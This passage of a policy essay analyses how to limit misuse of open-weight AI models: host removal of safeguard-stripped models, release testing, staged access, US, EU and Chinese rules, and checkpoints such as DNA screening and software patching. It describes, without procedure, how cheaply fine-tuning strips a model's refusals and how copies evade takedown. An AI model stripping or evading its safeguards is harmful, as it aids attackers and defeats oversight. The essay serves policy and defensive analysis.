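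An average can also be misleading when the buyers who matter most respond differently from the rest. If one buyer in ten intends to commit a crime, and 80% of those buyers find another source when a rule stops them, compared with 40% of everyone else, average displacement is 44%. With the earlier values for the other inputs, the net reduction is 30% overall but only 11% among buyers who intend to commit a crime. A count of guns would therefore make the rule look almost three times as effective as it was at keeping guns from criminals.

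### The same calculation for modified models

None of the three inputs is known for modified AI models. If a law required hosts to remove models without safeguards, the share under control would be the proportion of copies that people get from those hosts. Nearly all the counts cover only Hugging Face, so they don't measure how many copies people get through other websites, file-sharing networks or private messages.

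The fraction stopped would depend on how well hosts could recognise such models. Many uploaders now advertise what they have done, which makes their models easy to find. They would probably stop advertising it if a law made that a reason for removal, and the fraction stopped would fall.

Displacement is the hardest to estimate, because it differs for files and for users. After Civitai banned models of real people, about one in seven of the banned models, by a rough estimate, turned up on Hugging Face. A similar figure for guns would be encouraging, because a person who fails to get a gun stays without one, whereas a single surviving copy of a model can serve everybody.

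A host might carry 100 modified models and remove 80, of which ten reappear on another site. The number of available files then falls by 70%. But if the ten are the most popular, or close substitutes for the rest, nine out of ten people who would have used a removed model might download one of them instead. In that case, if users had been spread evenly over the 100 models, the number of users would fall by 8% (0.8 × 0.1).

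The result could be better than that if small obstacles discourage people. 10a Labs linked the growth in software built on modified models to a service that made the models easy to install, so making them harder to find might deter casual users. It would do less to deter someone planning a fraud, like the dangerous gun buyers in the example.

Old copies are a bigger problem for models than for guns. Police remove thousands of ghost guns from circulation every year, and others break or get lost. A downloaded model doesn't wear out, and nobody seizes copies in any number. Users have reason to replace it only when something better comes along, so a control on new modified models would take effect only as fast as users replaced their old ones.

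Hosts could supply some of the missing numbers. A host could publish how many accounts downloaded a group of modified models before it removed them, and how many of those accounts later downloaded a close substitute from the same site. That would give researchers a minimum figure for displacement. They still couldn't see moves to other sites unless several hosts pooled their records, which would mean tracking downloads much more closely than most users would accept.

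## Limits on releasing weights, and defences outside the model

Hosts and police can do little about a model once people have saved copies of it. That matters less if the developer never publishes the most dangerous weights, or if an attacker with a modified model still can't get the materials for an attack. Keeping those materials from attackers depends on outsiders such as DNA suppliers, who may never deal with an AI model.

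### Testing a model before publication

Each developer currently decides for itself whether to release a model's weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Those companies may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not check.

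A public test would replace these private judgements with a common standard. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks, which would be stricter for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and developers would not publish those models' weights.

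A model's tier would depend on four factors: its capabilities, how independently it can act, the stakes in the field where people will use it, and its purpose and safety record. The factor that gave the highest tier would decide, so a developer could not lower the tier of a powerful model by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to audit the developer's evidence and assign tiers from it.

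If testers can remove a model's safeguards, the model would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move up a tier. Nearly every open-weight model would fail that test, so in practice access would depend on capabilities. The top tier is also defined partly by closeness to the best existing models, which is a poor guide to danger because a model well behind the leaders can still help someone make a weapon.

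The most direct evidence of danger comes from an uplift trial, in which one group of novices works with a model and another works without it. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, and chance could easily explain the difference. The trial took eight weeks and tested models that are now far out of date. A regulator would need faster tests to decide on a release, and would have to accept weaker evidence.

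Experts can also disagree about what the evidence means. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised biological design tools and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen alone. The RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance. Both accepted that an attacker still needed real expertise, but the National Academies report supports watching and waiting, while the RAND report supports acting soon. Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes to set the thresholds with biologists, chemists and security agencies, who can contribute classified information.

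Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any American licensing rule should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. A possible template is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, and to go to court and justify any ban. An AI regulator under the same rules could not block a release by leaving the application unanswered.

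### Staged access and delay

Developers have options between publishing weights and keeping them secret. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only verified researchers download the riskiest models, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patient data. A more cautious option is a sandbox, where researchers run experiments on the developer's machines without receiving the weights.

Verified downloads have failed before. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. A single dishonest or careless recipient can leak the weights, and a scheme is more likely to admit one as it admits more people. Sandboxes avoid this risk but give the developer control over who may study its model and how.

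Delay gives other people time to prepare. How much time depends on competitors as well as the developer:

time gained = the shorter of the developer's delay and the wait for an equivalent release.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, with no fixed release date, because it feared misuse. In August, two graduate students from Brown University published their own model of the same size and similar quality. OpenAI released the full version in November, nine months after the announcement, but withholding it had delayed public access to a comparable model by at most six months.

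Developers of closed models now delay wider release to help defenders. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners under Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. The partners use the time to look for flaws in their software. An open-weight developer could also give defenders time by running its model as a closed service for some months before publishing the weights.

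The same report says the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, though an official denied that the White House approves private releases. Whoever runs a staged release also chooses who gets access first, and a government could use that power to favour its friends.

### From monitoring to exemption in Washington

In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. But it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act if the danger grew. NTIA worried that rival countries could use American weights for military and intelligence work. It also thought that open weights could strengthen ties with allies, and that restrictions might lead other states to restrict open software.

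President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created government reviews before release, but only for some closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that participating companies give officials 30 days to examine a model. The framework, which the White House has not published, doesn't define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that qualify a model for review. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

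The government has therefore kept to NTIA's advice against restriction, but its main system of advance checks exempts open-weight models and covers only those that developers can still withdraw. Separately, a Commerce Department testing centre has evaluated Chinese open-weight models after their release. The exemption may not last, as officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the reviews to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review if their capabilities jumped.

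The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so identical checks would produce paperwork without equal protection. But this difference supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because a check before release is most valuable when it is the last chance to act, as it is for open models.

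The US government has been much stricter with closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government could stop access overnight only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.

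### Europe and China

The European Union lets developers publish weights but expects those with the most capable models to assess the dangers first. Its voluntary code of practice, issued in July 2025, applies to open and closed models. Signatories promise not to put a model on the market if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. Because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, the code stresses safeguards and documentation beforehand. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. With open weights, that would end the official downloads, but people could still use the copies they had saved.

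China has encouraged open release but is preparing limits. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but it would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exclude anything already public. Consultation ended on 15 November, though some exporters had to register transfers from the day of the proposal.

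China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). They would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). At about the same time, Z.ai was publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills (EconoTimes, 2026).

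Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to end up with three levels of control: free release for basic models, security review for leading ones and domestic use only for the most sensitive. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratory leaders told visitors to a 2026 conference that they felt no government pressure to close their models. It also describes the Chinese consensus for open release as less durable than the laboratories believe.

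The Chinese draft would control some transfers of the models themselves and leave online services alone, while the American order to Anthropic restricted an online service and left published weights alone. The Chinese approach fits the problem of modified models better, because users of an online service never receive the weights. But it is partly meant to keep valuable technology in China, and a model that is harmless to China's interests could still be dangerous elsewhere.

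### Who publishes their best models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate the use of open models, according to the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of weaker models. Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, calls it the largest open-weight model yet.

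Meta was once the main American champion of open release but has become more selective. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article, quotes Meta's judgement that one recent model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". National AI projects that relied on Meta may need another supplier. The article counts six national projects built wholly or partly on models from Mistral, a French company, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

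### The arguments against restriction

Gomes makes the most developed case that restricting open weights would concentrate power. He cites research that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Most countries can't train a leading model, so without open weights they would have to send their data to a foreign company and accept its terms. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, customers abroad saw how quickly they could lose access to such a service.

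This argument is strong against broad restrictions but weaker against narrow ones. Gomes writes that countries without advanced chips mostly download smaller models that run on ordinary servers. Those models would still be available under a test that stopped only the few most dangerous releases. Such a test would harm countries and companies that can run the largest models but can't train them.

Gomes warns that restriction would push users towards unsupervised sources. In support, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, of whom 69% suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. Both examples show that people evade controls, but neither measures how many people the controls deter.

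A second argument is that safety researchers need weights to study how refusals work and how easily they can be removed. Much of the evidence about safeguard removal exists because Meta and Alibaba published their models. Sandboxes could replace some of this access, but a company might turn away a critic or forbid an embarrassing experiment. Toh and Jain would require access for auditors in the upper two tiers, but a student with an unexpected idea would still find it harder to test it than today.

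Openness also has security benefits. A hospital or defence contractor that runs an open model can keep its data to itself and go on using the model if the supplier fails. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, adds that customers avoid being locked into one provider. The companies that sell chips and cloud services profit from wide use of open models, but their letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released. The comparison with open-source software, where many people can find flaws and everyone benefits from the fix, works only in part, because a user who wants the safeguards gone can simply decline the fix.

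The hardest objection to answer is that foreign developers would not comply. The best Chinese open-weight model already outscores the best American one, so holding back American weights would do little to limit the general ability of the models available to attackers. Fortune (2026) observes that the American exemption leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary review would not have covered them anyway. One lobbyist told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that voluntary review "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

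Supporters of restriction can reply that China has its own reasons to keep hacking and weapons knowledge from spreading, as its October draft suggests. A shared rule on a few dangers is more plausible than a shared policy on openness. If only some countries join, the rule can still delay the spread of this knowledge in fields where their developers lead, unless an equivalent model is already public.

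### Where the two sides differ

Özcan and colleagues, like Gomes, reject a simple choice between open and closed models and accept that released weights can't be recalled. But Özcan and colleagues would make a model's release depend on showing that it is safe, even if some models then remained closed to most of the world. Gomes would instead allow wide release and build controls into the chips that run the models.

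Gomes's plan has three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, each copy of a very capable model would be tied to approved hardware, and the hardware would lose some functions if it failed to report at regular intervals. The chips could report totals without revealing what their owners were working on. Gomes accepts that the rules would not cover older chips for years.

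The first rule has the same weakness he criticises in European law, because removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as a large training run. At the speed assumed earlier for a leading chip, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model to remove its refusals takes about nine minutes of one chip's work. The rule tying copies to approved hardware would be more effective, but only if the developer released the model in a locked form, which would stop users from running it wherever they liked.

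A narrow test before release looks more practical for the next few years, because it needs no new chips and applies to only a few developers. It can't do much about capable models that are already public or developers that refuse to take part, so protection from those has to come from other measures.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs materials as well as advice. One way to get them is to order synthetic DNA, which companies make to a customer's specification and post to laboratories. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a guide for policy specialists, stresses that nobody can monitor a downloaded model, but a DNA company can see the order whichever model the customer used.

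To screen an order, a company uses software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist examines any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. It may fill an order from a university laboratory that studies influenza, but should refuse one from an unknown buyer with a home address. Free screening software exists, so cost is a poor reason for small companies not to screen.

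Most large suppliers screen voluntarily, but the United States had no general legal requirement to screen at the start of 2026. Federal law restricts possession of listed pathogens and of genetic material that can directly produce some of them. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to require suppliers to screen. Britain has voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the Parliament and member states must approve it before it becomes binding.

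Tests have shown why voluntary screening isn't enough. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them sent the fragments, which could not infect anyone as delivered.

In a later test, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft used AI protein-design software to generate more than 70,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins. Screening programs missed many of these because their sequences no longer resembled the originals. Before publishing, the researchers worked privately with the programs' makers on improvements. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Nobody made the proteins, so the danger of the remaining 3% is unknown.

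The two results point to different remedies. Better software can deal with unfamiliar sequences, as the Microsoft project showed. Reaching companies that don't use it or that ignore its warnings takes a legal duty, inspections and surprise test orders. Suppliers also need a lawful way to share information about suspicious orders, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

DNA screening is much like licensing gun dealers, and buyers can get around it in the same way, by making the product themselves. Laboratories can buy desktop machines that make short pieces of DNA, just as gun-makers can buy printers. The 2024 framework therefore asked the machines' manufacturers to check their customers too. DNA screening has some advantages over printer blocking, because the machines are specialised, expensive and far less common than printers, and turning DNA into a working virus still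 takes laboratory skill. Screening won't stop an attacker who gets a pathogen from nature or steals it from a laboratory.

### Repairing software faster

AI-assisted hacking has a checkpoint too, but millions of people have to maintain it. An attacker usually needs a flaw in the victim's software. If the software's maker fixes the flaw and the victim installs the fix first, the attack fails however capable the attacker's model is.

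In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse in which government and companies deal with software flaws together. The Treasury leads it, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. If defenders also get early access to a new model, the clearinghouse could help them repair flaws in the months before a comparable open-weight model appears. This time is most useful for widely shared software, where one repair protects every customer who installs it.

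Many customers won't install a software patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017, and in May the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England that had not updated their machines. Some medical and industrial equipment can't be updated without stopping work or losing certification. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI models help them exploit it sooner.

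DNA screening and software repair therefore fail in different ways. A few suppliers can stop a dangerous DNA order even if the potential victims do nothing. With software, each organisation has to protect itself, and those with the least money and staff are the slowest to do so. Governments can help by paying for repairs to widely used free software, requiring manufacturers to support products for longer, and making updates automatic where a failed update would not endanger anyone.

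### Harms with no later checkpoint

Some other crimes also depend on an institution that can stop them. A fraudster may write convincing messages with a modified model, but usually needs a bank to move the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to a limit of £85,000. This gives them a reason to delay suspicious payments.

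| Harm | Later step where someone can intervene | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | DNA supplier checks the order and the customer | Suppliers that don't screen; pathogens from other sources |
| Hacking | Software maker repairs the flaw and the user installs the repair | Slow or impossible updates |
| Fraud | Bank delays or blocks the payment | Cash, cryptocurrency and payments abroad |
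| Abusive images | None before someone makes the image; hosts can remove it after sharing | Private copies and direct messages |

Abusive images are the clearest case of a harm with no checkpoint outside the model. The offender needs a computer, a model and sometimes a photograph of the victim, which may already be on social media, so there are no materials to order and no payment to block. Making a sexual image of a real child is itself a harm, and removing the image after it has spread through a school comes too late. Targeted harassment and extremist propaganda are similar, because the text or picture itself does the damage.

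For these harms, the developer's choices before release matter more. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported more than 1,000 known child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links that developers had used to train image models. Developers can remove such material and can exclude all sexual images from the training data. Stability AI, a British company, filtered adult images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Many users disliked the result and stayed with the previous version, which they already had.

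A release test designed for the most powerful models would also miss this problem. Image generators that run on a home computer are far too small to reach thresholds meant for leading language models, and they give no help with weapons. A test for them would have to check whether users can readily make abusive images, and the testers would need a legal defence like Britain's.
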